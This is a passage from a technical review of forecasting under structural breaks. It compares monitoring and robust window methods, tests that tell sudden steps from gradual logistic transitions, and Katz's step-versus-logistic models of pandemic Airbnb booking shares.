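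Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, asked whether forecasters should watch for breaks and react, or use robust methods all the time. Their monitoring procedure adds up an autoregression's one-step forecast errors and signals a break when the total crosses a boundary. After five more observations, it starts to mix in a forecast based only on post-break data, and steadily increases that forecast's weight over the next 20 or 60 periods.

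The table shows some of their simulation results for a single sudden break in the constant. Each figure is an RMSFE divided by that of an autoregression estimated on all the data, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Method | No break | Constant rises from 0 to 0.8 | Constant rises from 0 to 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, mixing over 20 periods | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Rolling window of 20 | 1.09 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
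| Rolling window of 60 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Averaging across windows | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Exponential weights, α = 0.05 | 1.04 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Exponential weights, average of α = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | 1.25 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

Monitoring is safe but improves forecasts little, because it detects breaks late and often misses small ones. The short window reduces the error most after a large break but increases it by 9% when there is no break. Averaging across windows adds almost no error when there is no break and still provides much of the short window's improvement when there is one.

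The results on real data were similar. For 94 UK series from 2000 to 2008, averaging across windows cut the RMSFE by about 10% on average, and monitoring with the shorter mixing period cut it by about 3%. For 97 US series from 1975 to 1986, every robust method was worse on average than using all the data, by 1% to 4% for most methods and by 22% for the fast exponential weights (those with α from 0.1 to 0.3). Tests on the full samples found breaks in 33 of the UK series but only six of the US ones, so there was less to gain in the US. The fast exponential weights were also risky, and for one US series after 1998 their RMSFE was almost 16 times the benchmark's.

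Eklund and colleagues tested only one-step forecasts and left out last-value and differenced forecasts. Their results support averaging across windows as a default for forecasting the next month or quarter when the forecaster doesn't know whether a break has occurred.

### Neural networks and pretrained models

Learned forecasters also have no explicit formula for a break. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) tested how a sudden level shift affects one of them, a small neural network called NHITS. They compared it with Seasonal Naive, which repeats the value from the same month a year earlier, and AutoETS, which automatically selects a form of exponential smoothing.

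They generated 300 monthly series of 144 observations, repeated this five times, and had each method forecast the last 18 months. Then they added one level shift of three times the series' median standard deviation and measured how much the mean absolute scaled error increased. This metric divides a forecast's average absolute error by that of a seasonal naive forecast on past data. Without a shift, the errors were 1.012 for Seasonal Naive, 0.807 for AutoETS and 0.716 for NHITS.

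| Position of the shift | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 months before the forecast origin | 0.000 | +0.070 | +0.005 |
| 36 months before | 0.000 | +0.070 | +0.014 |
| 18 months before | 0.000 | +0.078 | +0.334 |
| 6 months before | +1.140 | +0.150 | +1.393 |
| 1 month before | +1.620 | +1.441 | +1.903 |
| 6 months after | +1.140 | +1.280 | +1.333 |

The differences follow from the data each method uses. Seasonal Naive repeats the last twelve months. If the shift came six months before the origin, 12 of its 18 forecasts copy a month from before the shift. If it came one month before, 17 do. The increases in its error are proportional to these counts.

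One month after the shift, all three methods forecast poorly. By six months, AutoETS has almost recovered, but NHITS still has most of the extra error. NHITS uses only the last 18 observations, so at that point its input contains twelve months at the old level and six at the new one. Once the shift is well outside that window, it has almost no effect. AutoETS uses the whole history, and even a shift six years back slightly increases its error.

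The most accurate method in stable conditions was therefore the least accurate shortly after a break. The experiment covers only sudden shifts, and Sprangers and colleagues caution that results for their small models may not apply to large ones.

Large pretrained models, often called foundation models, learn from a huge collection of series and then forecast a new one. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, explain that such a model uses the new series' history as input while its parameters stay fixed. The weight it gives each past month can depend on the pattern in that history. But, as they point out, this is not a model of how the underlying process changes.

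After a break, a pretrained model forecasts from its context window (the history it receives as input) and its training data. In month 4, the hotel's window would contain a long flat stretch followed by four months of rising bookings. The training data determine how the model continues that pattern. If similar patterns in training usually levelled off, the forecast will probably be flat, and if they usually kept rising, it will probably rise. The training data may therefore supply a shape even though the user hasn't chosen one.

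Those data are often partly synthetic. Sprangers and colleagues report that the training data for Google's TimesFM included about three million synthetic series, built from autoregressive processes, seasonal patterns, trends and step functions. Other models, such as TempoPFN, were trained only on synthetic series.

When Sprangers and colleagues trained small models on synthetic series, the models failed on hourly data because few of the training series had a daily cycle. Adding such cycles reduced the error by 43% to 63%. A lack of slow S-shaped transitions in the training data might cause similar failures, but the experiment did not vary them.

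Pretrained models may also struggle with unfamiliar data. In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) tested TimesFM and two other pretrained models with two years of daily electricity use from one home. The models had forecast simple repeating waves well but struggled with the household data. Even after further training on those data, TimesFM, which has more than 500 million parameters, had a mean absolute error of 4.49, compared with 4.28 for a network with fewer than 50,000 parameters trained only on them. The researchers used only one household and were testing unfamiliar patterns in general, not level shifts.

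## Tests that tell a step from a gradual change

The hotel can forecast next month's bookings without choosing between a step and a gradual change, but it has to choose one to forecast next year's, and it may want to base that choice on the data. Statistical tests can help answer three questions: whether anything changed, whether the change was abrupt or smooth, and whether allowing for it would improve the forecasts. A test for one usually provides little evidence about the other two.

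### Did anything change?

Chow (1960) proposed a test for an analyst who knows when the change would have happened. The analyst fits one regression to all n observations, then fits separate regressions before and after that date. If each regression has k coefficients, the test statistic is

F = [(SSR_all − SSR_before − SSR_after)/k] / [(SSR_before + SSR_after)/(n − 2k)]

where SSR is a sum of squared residuals. The numerator measures how much the split improves the fit, and the denominator estimates the variance of the noise.

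Suppose the hotel has 24 months of data before the break and four after it, with a noise standard deviation of 5. If bookings jumped by 20 points, F is about 55, ignoring the effect of noise on the two averages. The 5% critical value is about 4.2, so the test easily detects the change. If bookings follow the slow path instead, they average only 3.2 points above the old level in the first four months, and F is about 1.4. The test would probably miss this change, even though it will eventually reach 20 points.

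If the break date is unknown, the analyst can calculate F at every possible date and keep the largest value, as Quandt (1960) suggested. The largest of many values is often high by chance, so this test needs a higher critical value. Andrews (1993) worked out the distribution. For one coefficient and a search that leaves out 15% of the sample at each end, the 5% critical value is 8.85, compared with 3.84 for a known date in a large sample. Like Bai and Perron's minimum segment length, leaving out the ends prevents the search from placing a break in the most recent data, in this case the last 18 of 120 months.

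A test for one break can also fail to detect two. If bookings jump from 100 to 120 and later return to 100, any single split leaves a mixture of both levels on at least one side. Casini and Perron therefore recommend starting with a double-maximum test, which computes a statistic for each number of breaks up to a limit, such as five, and uses the largest.

Autocorrelation causes the opposite error. If bookings follow an autoregression with ρ = 0.8, the average of a long segment has about nine times the variance it would have if the months were independent. If an analyst ignores this when testing for a change in the average, the F statistic will be about 9 even when nothing has changed. Some corrections for autocorrelation estimate the noise from a model without a break, so they count a large shift as noise. Casini and Perron cite simulations in which the power of one such test could fall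 to zero as the shift grew.

### A test designed for gradual change

Lin and Teräsvirta's test, which González and colleagues used to choose the number of transitions in inflation, has a logistic transition as its alternative. The model is

y_t = μ + Δ·σ(κ(t − τ)) + e_t

where e_t is the noise. If κ is 0, σ equals one half at every date, so the curve is flat whatever the values of Δ and τ. The data then contain no information about either parameter, and the usual theory for testing κ = 0 does not apply.

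Lin and Teräsvirta avoid the problem by replacing the logistic function with an approximation around κ = 0:

σ(x) ≈ 1/2 + x/4 − x³/48

Substituting κ(t − τ) for x and collecting the powers of t gives an ordinary regression:

y_t = b₀ + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃t³ + e_t

Here b₁ = Δ(κ/4 − κ³τ²/16), b₂ = Δκ³τ/16 and b₃ = −Δκ³/48. All three are zero if κ is zero, so the analyst can test for a transition with a standard F-test on the coefficients of t, t² and t³. If the model has explanatory variables whose coefficients might change, the analyst multiplies each by the same three powers. This test doesn't require a search over dates or a nonlinear fit.

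### Why a rejection does not reveal the shape

Lin and Teräsvirta's test is designed to detect gradual change and the largest-F test to detect sudden change, but each also responds to the other kind, so a rejection of constancy by either test does not establish which kind occurred. For example, a straight line in t explains 75% of the variation in a noise-free step in the middle of a long sample, and adding t² and t³ raises this to 86%. Lin and Teräsvirta's test will therefore often reject constancy when the change is a sudden jump.

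A single step can also closely approximate a gradual shift. In the gradual shift that Boutahar simulated, a step explains about 93% of the variation in the mean. His own test detected sudden and gradual shifts about equally often, both in samples of 100 and in samples of 30, where it detected 47.3% of the sudden shifts and 46.6% of the gradual ones.

A rejection means a constant level fits poorly. To learn whether the change was a step or gradual, the analyst has to compare the step and logistic models directly.

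### Comparing a step with a logistic

The standard chi-squared critical values are unreliable for testing a step against a logistic transition. The usual theory requires the simpler model to correspond to a definite, finite value of each parameter in the more general one. A step is the limit of a logistic transition as κ goes to infinity, so no finite κ gives an exact step. Once the whole transition fits between two monthly observations, raising κ further or moving τ within that month does not change the fit, so neither parameter has a definite value.

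One alternative is an information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = n·ln(SSR/n) + p·ln(n)

where p is the number of parameters, and lower values are better. The logistic has one more parameter than the step, so it has to improve the first term by more than ln(n).

The table shows this for the hotel if bookings stay at 100 for 24 months and then follow the slow path. The noise has a standard deviation of 5. The second column compares the true curve with the best-fitting single step.

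| Data up to month | Improvement in fit over the best step | Penalty for the extra parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 24 | 8.9 | 3.9 |

In month 4 BIC will nearly always favour the step, even though the change is gradual, because it penalises the logistic's extra complexity. By month 12 the logistic is ahead on average, but noise typically moves the improvement in fit by about 5 in either direction, so the step will still win in many samples. The transition is almost over by then, so the answer is of little use to the forecaster.

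A bootstrapped comparison is better at showing when the analyst cannot tell a step from a logistic transition. The analyst fits a step, adds randomly resampled residuals to it to create, say, a thousand artificial series, and fits both models to each. The results show how much better a logistic fits by chance when the true change is a step. If the improvement in the real data exceeds that in 98% of the artificial series, a step is implausible. The analyst then repeats the exercise with the fitted logistic as the truth. Often the comparison rules out neither shape, and the forecaster should keep both. If the residuals are autocorrelated, the analyst should resample them in blocks of consecutive months.

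### Looking for a jump in a smooth curve

The true path may be neither a step nor a logistic. Müller and Stadtmüller (1999), in *Discontinuous versus Smooth Regression*, test for jumps without specifying the rest of the curve, using squared differences between observations one period apart, two periods apart, and so on. Hušková (1999) studied a related contrast in *Gradual changes versus abrupt changes*.

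If the level jumps once by Δ, one pair of neighbouring observations straddles the jump, as do two pairs two months apart and three pairs three months apart. Each of these pairs adds Δ² to the sum of squared differences, so the sum grows in proportion to the distance between observations. On a smooth curve, differences over short distances are roughly proportional to the distance, so their squares start small and grow roughly with the square of the distance. Noise adds about the same amount at every distance.

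| Distance between observations | Sum for a step of 20 | Sum for a logistic (Δ = 20, κ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 400 | 33 |
| 2 months | 800 | 131 |
| 3 months | 1,200 | 289 |

These sums exclude noise. The increase from one month to two is 400 for the step and 98 for the logistic, so the logistic looks like a jump of about 10 points (the square root of 98). Weekly data would shrink the apparent jump to about 5 points, because the curve changes less from week to week.

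Noise makes the test much harder. In 100 months of data with a noise standard deviation of 2, noise alone gives the increase a standard deviation of about 110, and the step stands out. With a noise standard deviation of 5, the standard deviation of the increase rises to about 700, and neither pattern is visible.

### False breaks in data that change smoothly

Many analysts skip these comparisons and run a program that estimates the number of breaks, then treat each estimated break as a sudden event. Nishi (2026), in *Estimating Time-Varying Parameters of Various Smoothness in Linear Models via Kernel Regression*, tested this practice on simulated data in which a regression coefficient changed smoothly but also jumped twice, 30% and 70% of the way through the sample. In one design, the smooth part rose from about 0 to 2 with a hump in the middle.

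Nishi compared Bai and Perron's sequential test, which adds breaks until the next one is insignificant, with BIC and two modified criteria. The table shows how often each method found more breaks than the two real ones in that design, with the larger of two jump sizes.

| Observations | Sequential test | BIC | Modified BIC (Kurozumi and Tuvaandorj) | Modified Schwarz criterion (Liu, Wu and Zidek) |
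|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 13% | 20% | under 1% |
| 200 | 38% | 21% | 24% | under 1% |
| 400 | 64% | 48% | 49% | under 1% |
| 800 | 93% | 90% | 87% | 3% |

With enough data, BIC favors fitting a smooth rise as a series of steps. The gain in fit from adding steps grows roughly in proportion to the number of observations, while BIC's penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number.

The modified Schwarz criterion's heavier penalty prevented most false breaks but also made it miss real ones. When the smooth part was wavier and the jumps were smaller, it found fewer than two breaks in 38% of samples of 100 observations and 26% of samples of 200. Casini and Perron cite simulations in which the sequential test counted breaks more accurately than information criteria, but in the design shown above it produced the most false breaks. The best method for counting steps therefore depends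 on whether the rest of the series is stable, which the analyst usually doesn't know.

Nishi's simulations show that estimated break dates are weak evidence that the changes were sudden. Every sample contained two real jumps, so the simulations did not test how often the methods find breaks in purely smooth data.

### A pair of tests for related series

Liao and Wang (2026), in *Testing for Smooth Structural Change in Cointegrated Systems*, treat whether something changed and how it changed as separate questions. Their tests are for cointegrated series, which wander individually but keep a stable relation to each other, as bookings and airport arrivals might. The model describes both this relation and how fast each series returns to it after a disturbance.

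The analyst must know the date of an event that may have changed the system. The analyst estimates the relation and the adjustment speeds from data before the event as a baseline, then re-estimates them at a grid of later dates, giving more weight to observations near each date. The first test measures how much worse the baseline fits the later data than these local estimates do. The second test checks for a jump or a kink in the path of the estimates. At each date, it compares the fit of one straight line through the nearby estimates with the fit of two separate lines, one on each side of the date. If two lines fit much better, that is evidence against a smooth path. The critical values for both tests come from a bootstrap.

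Liao and Wang simulated systems of two series 1,000 times at each sample size, with half the observations before the event. The tests had a nominal error rate of 5%.

| Observations after the event | Test 1: false rejections | Test 1: detects a smooth change | Test 2: false rejections | Test 2: detects a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10.1% | 25.2% | 8.4% | 12.7% |
| 500 | 4.6% | 52.4% | 7.5% | 53.6% |
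| 1,000 | 3.2% | 81.7% | 7.3% | 80.2% |
| 5,000 | 3.8% | 95.2% | 7.8% | 88.3% |
| 10,000 | 3.9% | 98.1% | 6.2% | 92.3% |

With 200 observations after the event, or almost 17 years of monthly data, the second test detected a jump hardly more often than it raised a false alarm, even though the jump was large and roughly doubled the adjustment speeds. A thousand observations gave reasonable power, but only daily or more frequent data provide that many. The second test's false rejection rates may also be too favourable. As written, the formula for the smooth change moves the parameters by only 2% to 3%, so the simulations hardly tested whether the method would mistake a large smooth transition for a jump.

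Liao and Wang applied the tests to daily prices of oil and gold and the dollar–euro exchange rate, with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 as the event. The first test rejected the old relation (p = 0.036), and the second did not reject a smooth path (p = 0.591). They conclude that the relation changed gradually.

The two p-values do not show whether the change was a step or gradual. The second test uses only estimates from after the invasion, so it cannot detect a jump on the day of the invasion. If the relation had changed at once and then stayed constant, the path after the invasion would have been perfectly smooth, and we would still expect the first test to reject and the second not to. The estimated path does drift after the invasion, which fits a gradual change better, but the tests do not measure how much of that drift is noise.

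A path that is smooth in this sense is also not necessarily logistic. A kink counts as a violation in the second test, so a ramp, though gradual, should fail it in a large enough sample.

### Does allowing for the break improve the forecast?

A break can be real without being worth modelling. Suppose the hotel's average shifts by Δ at a known date. A forecast from the full sample is biased because it includes old data, whereas a forecast from the post-break data is unbiased but noisier. The first has lower expected squared error if

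Δ < s·√(1/n_before + 1/n_after)

where s is the standard deviation of the noise. The right-hand side is the standard error of the estimated shift. With 96 months before the break, four after it and noise of 5, the threshold is about 2.6 points. The hotel would do better to ignore a smaller shift, even if it were certain that the shift had happened.

Boot and Pick (2017), in *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting under square error*, base a test on this condition. Their null hypothesis is that the break is just large enough for the two forecasts to be equally accurate, rather than that there is no break. For a known break date, this raises the 5% critical value from 3.84 to 7.00.

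If the date is unknown, the forecaster may start the post-break sample too late and waste data, or too early and include old data. The threshold therefore rises to as much as three standard errors. It is highest for breaks early in the sample. The critical value depends on the estimated date:

| Position of the break in the sample | Critical value for "a break occurred" | Critical value for "modelling it helps" |
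|---|---|---|
| 15% of the way through | 8.85 | 23.7 |
| 50% | 8.85 | 16.7 |
| 85% | 8.85 | 11.4 |

A statistic of 12 halfway through the sample would be strong evidence of a break, but not evidence that a forecaster should discard the earlier data.

In models with several coefficients, breaks can also cancel out in the forecast. Suppose the constant in the hotel's autoregression rises from 20 to 24 while ρ falls from 0.8 to 0.76. When bookings are at 100, the old and new equations both forecast 100 for next month. Boot and Pick's test is based only on the change in the forecast, so it would not indicate a need for correction.

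Boot and Pick examined 130 monthly US economic and financial series in moving windows of 120 months, with forecasts from 1970 to 2015. With a one-lag autoregression, the largest-F test found a break in 21.9% of windows, and their test found one worth modelling in 10.2%. With six lags, the shares were 11.4% and 3.7%. Forecasts that used only the breaks that passed their test had substantially lower squared errors on average than forecasts that used every break the largest-F test found. Some labour-market and consumption series had breaks worth modelling in up to 70% of windows, while price and stock-market series had hardly any.

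A forecaster can also combine the forecasts from the two samples instead of choosing one. Boot and Pick give the post-break forecast a weight of W/(1 + W), where W is the test statistic, and give the full-sample forecast the rest. If W is 4, the post-break forecast gets 80%. This combination was more accurate than the post-break forecast alone for nearly all break sizes and dates, except for large breaks near the end of the sample.

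The test assumes a step, so it is less useful during a slow transition. If bookings are still climbing, the average since the break is biased too, and the threshold doesn't account for this bias. The standard version also leaves out the last 15% of the sample, so it cannot help the hotel in month 4.

### Testing forecasts from rolling origins

The most direct way to choose between a step and a logistic is to see which would have forecast better. The analyst picks a past date as the forecast origin, fits both models to the data up to that date and forecasts the following months, then moves the origin forward by a month and repeats. Katz used this method to compare the two shapes on booking data from 2020.

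The analyst has to repeat every choice at each origin, including the break date and the values of τ and κ. A logistic whose midpoint was estimated from the complete series will seem to forecast well from an origin in month 4, but no forecaster could have known that midpoint then. If the statistics office later revised the data, the analyst should use the figures that were available at each origin.

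The usual test of equal accuracy, by Diebold and Mariano (1995), starts from the difference in squared errors at each origin:

d_t = (error of step forecast)² − (error of logistic forecast)²

The Diebold-Mariano test divides the average of d_t, the step model's forecast loss minus the logistic model's, by its standard error. A clearly positive result favours the logistic. Twelve-month-ahead forecasts made a month apart share eleven months of shocks, so the standard error has to allow for correlation between them. The standard critical values can also be wrong if one model is a special case of the other, as the step nearly is of the logistic.

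Boot and Pick describe such tests as ex post, because they evaluate forecasts after the outcomes are known, whereas their own test is ex ante. A hotel in month 4 has almost no outcomes to evaluate forecasts against, so it can use an ex post test only on earlier breaks or on other hotels.

The analyst should check interval coverage with the same rolling procedure, grouping the intervals by months since the break so that failures during the adjustment stay visible. The groups will be small. Even if twelve 80% intervals are correct and independent, there is a 7% chance that seven or fewer will contain the outcome, so coverage of 58% is not strong evidence that the intervals are too narrow.

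### A procedure

An analyst who has to choose a shape could proceed as follows:

1. Before testing, write down what caused the change, when it happened and which shape that cause suggests.
2. Test for a change with Chow's test if the date is known independently of the data. Otherwise use the largest-F or double-maximum test together with Lin and Teräsvirta's. Allow for autocorrelation.
3. Fit a step in the level, a step in the constant of an autoregression and a logistic transition. The second is needed because it can produce a gradual path from a sudden change.
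4. Compare the fits with a bootstrap, taking each model in turn as the truth. If more than one survives, forecast with all of the survivors and report how far apart they are at the horizon that matters.
5. If a step survives and the break is old enough, use Boot and Pick's test to decide whether to discard or downweight the earlier data.
6. Run the surviving models from rolling origins, with the last-value forecast as a benchmark. Report the average error, the RMSFE and the coverage separately for each horizon and for the adjustment period.
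7. Count the independent breaks in the comparison, not the forecasts.

The last step often changes the conclusion. Suppose the hotel compares the two models at twelve monthly origins during one adjustment period, and neighbouring values of d_t have a correlation of 0.8 that fades geometrically. The average of the twelve values is about as precise as the average of two independent ones. Even this overstates the evidence about future breaks, because all twelve values come from the same break. If bookings rose slowly this time, the logistic model will forecast better at most origins, but the next break may be sudden.

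Adding more series helps only if their breaks have different causes. Fifty hotels that closed in the same lockdown provide a better estimate of what happened in that lockdown, but they are still close to a single observation of how breaks unfold. If two methods are equally accurate, the one named in advance has a 1 in 32 chance of winning on five independent breaks in a row. An analyst who only counts wins therefore needs at least five breaks, all won by that method, to reject equal accuracy in its favour at the 5% level.

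## Step against logistic in pandemic booking data

In the directional-shift paper, Katz fitted three models to Airbnb bookings from 2020: one with no break, one with a step after February 2020, and one with a logistic transition starting at the same time. In the first of two applications, the logistic model's intervals were much more reliable than the step model's. In the second, the step model gave better point forecasts on average.

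### Forecasting shares instead of totals

The models forecast how bookings divide among categories, such as how far ahead guests book, rather than the total number. A hotel needs this information to interpret the bookings it already has. *Lead Times in Flux* (Katz, Savage and Coles, 2025) gives the example of a fictional town with 723 bookings for a date 17 days away. A year earlier, 69% of bookings had arrived by that point, so the usual method forecasts 723/0.69, or just under 1,050. But guests have started to book later, so the final number is 1,200.

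Statisticians call data made of shares that sum to one compositional. If the hotel modelled each share separately, its forecasts could add up to 103%, or one of them could be negative. Katz avoids this by modelling the logarithms of ratios between shares, which can take any value, and then converting back to shares. The observed shares scatter around their means according to a Dirichlet distribution, whose values are always positive and sum to one. Its precision φ controls the amount of scatter:

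variance of a share = μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ)

where μ is the mean share. For a share that averages 10%, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points if φ is 99 and 1.5 points if φ is 399.

Katz's main measure of point accuracy is the Aitchison distance. For each category, the analyst takes the logarithm of the forecast divided by the outcome, then subtracts the average of these logarithms. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

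The Aitchison distance depends heavily on small categories. Suppose the hotel forecasts that 50% of guests will book in the month of their stay, 40% one to three months ahead, and 10% earlier. If the outcome is 45%, 45% and 10%, the distance is 0.16. If it is 50%, 45% and 5%, the distance is 0.62, because the forecast for the smallest category is twice the outcome. The mean absolute error is 3.3 percentage points in both cases.

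### Direction, size, timing and dispersion

In the logistic model, a break multiplies each category's usual share by

exp(Δ·w_t·u_c)

and the model then rescales the shares so that they sum to one. The direction u_c is positive for categories that gain and negative for those that lose. Its values add up to zero and their squares add up to one. Δ is the size of the whole shift on the log-ratio scale, and w_t is the fraction of the shift completed by month t.

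For example, if Δ is 0.73 and the directions for the hotel's three categories are 0.71, 0 and −0.71, the shares move from 50%, 40% and 10% to 64.6%, 30.8% and 4.6%. The middle category loses share even though its direction is zero, because the first category gains more than the last one loses.

Katz calls w_t a gate. It is the logistic curve rescaled to stay at zero through ℓ, here February 2020:

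w_t = [σ(κ(t − τ)) − σ(κ(ℓ − τ))] / [1 − σ(κ(ℓ − τ))] for t after ℓ

All categories share this gate, so they must all shift on the same schedule. The model also includes a change in log precision, so the shares can scatter more or less after the break.

An earlier version of the paper, which covered only booking lead times in North America, estimates Δ = 0.73, κ = 0.85 and a midpoint τ 5.2 months after February. On this curve, the shift was 5% complete in April, 45% in July, 91% in October and 99% in January 2021. Guests moved towards booking in the month of their stay or the month before, and away from booking four or more months ahead. The logarithm of the precision fell by 0.18, so the typical deviation from the mean grew by about 9%.

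The step model replaces the gate with a step indicator and estimates a separate coefficient for each log ratio, so it can move the shares in any direction, as the logistic model can. But it has no midpoint or speed parameters, and its precision does not change. All three models include seasonal terms and allow each month's shares to depend on the previous month's.

### What the simulations show

Katz first tested the logistic model on 400 simulated series, half with slower transitions (κ = 0.5) and half with faster ones (κ = 1). The estimated direction was counted as correct if it was within 60 degrees of the true one, which it was in 78.5% of the slower transitions and 76.5% of the faster ones. In the series with a correct direction, the estimated size was almost unbiased, the typical error in timing was 2.2 months, and the 80% intervals had 79.6% coverage. Coverage across all 400 series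 was 79.5%.

Katz explains that reversing the signs of both the direction and the size gives the same forecast, so a fit with a "wrong" direction can still be valid. Sign reversal is unlikely to explain all the failures. The cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions averaged 0.96 in the successful fits and 0.71 overall, which implies an average of about −0.14 in the failed ones. If the failed fits had only reversed the signs, their average would have been close to −0.96. Some may not have settled on either sign, and others may have found a different direction altogether.

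In the simulations with extreme speeds described earlier, the model estimated κ poorly. With κ at 0.1, a transition that took 44 months would appear to take about four to six. Coverage still stayed close to 80%, so good coverage does not show that the model has estimated the speed of the change accurately. Coverage fell only when the shift partly reversed.

### Booking lead times

The first application uses the time between a booking and the stay, which is when Airbnb earns its fee. Katz divided bookings into ten categories, from the same month to nine or more months ahead, in four regions: North America, Latin America, Asia-Pacific, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EMEA).

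Katz estimated the models seven times for each region, first on data up to June 2020 and last on data up to December. This gives 28 forecasts one month ahead, for July 2020 to January 2021. There are fewer forecasts at longer horizons because the data end in January.

| Horizon | Model | Aitchison distance | Mean absolute error (points) | Coverage of 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (28 forecasts) | No break | 1.209 | 2.30 | 53.6% |
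| | Step | 0.932 | 1.88 | 66.1% |
| | Logistic | 0.921 | 1.73 | 79.6% |
| 3 months (20 forecasts) | No break | 1.196 | 2.45 | 39.0% |
| | Step | 0.910 | 2.05 | 57.5% |
| | Logistic | 0.947 | 1.84 | 75.0% |
| 6 months (8 forecasts) | No break | 1.067 | 2.96 | 43.8% |
| | Step | 0.664 | 1.48 | 56.3% |
| | Logistic | 0.768 | 2.04 | 75.0% |

One month ahead, the step and the logistic are almost equally accurate by Aitchison distance. This is probably because both start from the latest month's shares, which matter more than the shape at such a short horizon. The coverage of their intervals differs far more. Each model produced 280 intervals, one for each of ten categories in 28 forecasts. The outcome fell within 223 of the intervals for the logistic, 185 for the step and 150 for the model with no break.

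At six months, the step has better point forecasts on both measures. Katz's explanation is that the transition was largely over by the dates being forecast, so a flat level was approximately right. But the logistic curve is also flat once its transition is over, so the two models should differ only in the level they forecast, and the step should estimate that level less accurately. On the curve estimated for North America, the shift was on average only 11% complete from March to June 2020, compared with 98% in December. A step estimated from those four months should therefore be much too small.

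The logistic model may have overshot the final level, which is hard to estimate from early data. Lead times may also have begun to return to normal by December. By Aitchison distance, the no-break model was more accurate at six months than at one month, which would fit a partial return, but its mean absolute error was higher at six months. Forecasts for only two months, December and January, are not enough to separate these explanations.

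In the main models, each log ratio depends only on its own past. Katz also refitted the logistic model so that each could depend on the past of all nine, which added 144 parameters. The one-month distance rose from 0.921 to 1.461, and coverage fell to 44.6%. Using too many parameters for the short-run movements therefore increased the distance far more than replacing the logistic with a step, which raised it by only 0.011.

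### Lengths of stay

Katz and Savage (2025) report in *Slomads Rising* that stays of 28 nights or more made up 1.43% of Airbnb bookings in the United States before the pandemic, 2.72% from March 2020 to June 2021, and 2.04% afterwards. About half of the increase later reversed. The average stay rose from 3.7 nights to more than 6.5 during the first lockdowns and later settled near 4.1.

Katz and Savage fitted a time-series model with a separate level for each of the three periods. It fitted better than a model without these levels (p = 0.015), and they conclude that there was a structural level shift. They did not fit a gradual alternative, so their result doesn't show that the shift was a step.

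In the second application, Katz divided stays into seven categories and forecast each category's share in three regions, using the same seven forecast dates. The table shows the results for forecasts one month ahead.

| Region | Distance, no break | Distance, step | Distance, logistic | Coverage, step | Coverage, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMEA | 0.434 | 0.327 | 0.320 | 81.6% | 79.6% |
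| Latin America | 0.265 | 0.149 | 0.268 | 79.6% | 83.7% |
| North America | 0.324 | 0.159 | 0.154 | 87.8% | 93.9% |
| All three | 0.341 | 0.212 | 0.247 | 83.0% | 85.7% |

The step's overall lead comes entirely from Latin America, where long stays rose most sharply and fell back furthest. There the logistic did no better than a forecast that ignored the break. In the other two regions combined, the logistic was slightly ahead, at 0.237 against 0.243 for the step.

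Both models' intervals are acceptable in this application. Six months ahead, the step model still has a smaller distance than the logistic (0.385 against 0.448), and their coverage is 80.3% and 78.2% respectively.

Katz left Asia-Pacific out of the main comparison because stay lengths there hardly changed. The logistic model was the most accurate of the three in that region, at 0.203 against 0.242 for the step model. Including Asia-Pacific would narrow the step model's overall lead from 0.035 to about 0.016, so the exclusion did not favour Katz's own model.

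### Why a reversal favours the step

Neither a step nor a logistic curve can follow a series back towards its old level. But the step's estimated size is an average over the months since the break, so it can happen to be close to where the series ends up after turning back.

Suppose the hotel's monthly bookings are 100 before a break, then 104, 112, 120 and 116 in the four months after it, and later settle at 108. The step model forecasts the average of those four months, 113. A logistic curve that fits them well levels off near 118. Both forecasts are too high, the step model's by 5 and the logistic's by about 10.

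Based on the two applications, Katz recommends the logistic model when forecasters mainly need reliable intervals and expect the shift to go roughly one way, and the step model when they mainly need accurate point forecasts or the shift may reverse.

The rule fits the results because Katz derived it from them. Applying it during a break is harder because the forecaster has to know whether the shift will reverse. The average US stay had peaked before the first forecast, so forecasters had a warning that the shift in stay lengths could reverse, but they may have had no such warning for lead times.

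Katz and colleagues studied lead times in four US cities from 2018 to 2022 and found a sharp initial change followed by a partial recovery. In 2020, median lead times for domestic stays rose 17% in Boston but fell 11% in San Francisco and 8% in Miami. In 2021, domestic lead times increased in all four cities. The city figures group stays by check-in date and give longer stays more weight, so they may not match Katz's regional data. But if the regions followed a similar path, the shift in the first application may look one-way partly because the data stop in January 2021.

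### A better shape or wider intervals?

The step model estimates the full shift from the months observed so far, so its forecasts are more likely to lag the change than to lead it, as the hotel's estimated step did. This casts doubt on Katz's explanation that the step's coverage is low because it applies the full shift at once.

The six-month lead-time forecasts suggest a different explanation. The step was closer to the outcomes than the logistic on both measures, but fewer of its intervals contained them, so the logistic's intervals must have been considerably wider. They were about 1.7 times as wide as the step's, according to a rough calculation that assumes normal errors with size proportional to the Aitchison distance. One month ahead, where the point forecasts were almost equally good, the ratio is about 1.3. Widening the step's intervals by a third would have brought their coverage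 close to 80%.

The logistic model's intervals are wider partly because they include uncertainty about the size and timing of the transition, as a forecaster's intervals should, and partly because only the logistic model has a change in precision. According to the earlier version of the paper, precision was otherwise constant in the lead-time models, so the step model estimated one level of scatter from 74 months before the break and only four to ten after it. If shares became harder to predict during the pandemic, the step model's intervals would have been too narrow whatever the shape of the shift.

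The stay-length results are consistent with this. Katz let the precision of every model there follow a trend and a seasonal pattern, and the step model's coverage was 83.0%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the data and the kind of break also differed.

Some evidence also suggests that the logistic's advantage does not come only from wider forecasts. Katz computed a log score, on which higher values are better, using only the best estimates of the parameters, so the score does not reflect parameter uncertainty. In the earlier North American results, the logistic still scored 27.4 against the step's 20.4, so either its central forecasts or its estimate of precision must have been better.

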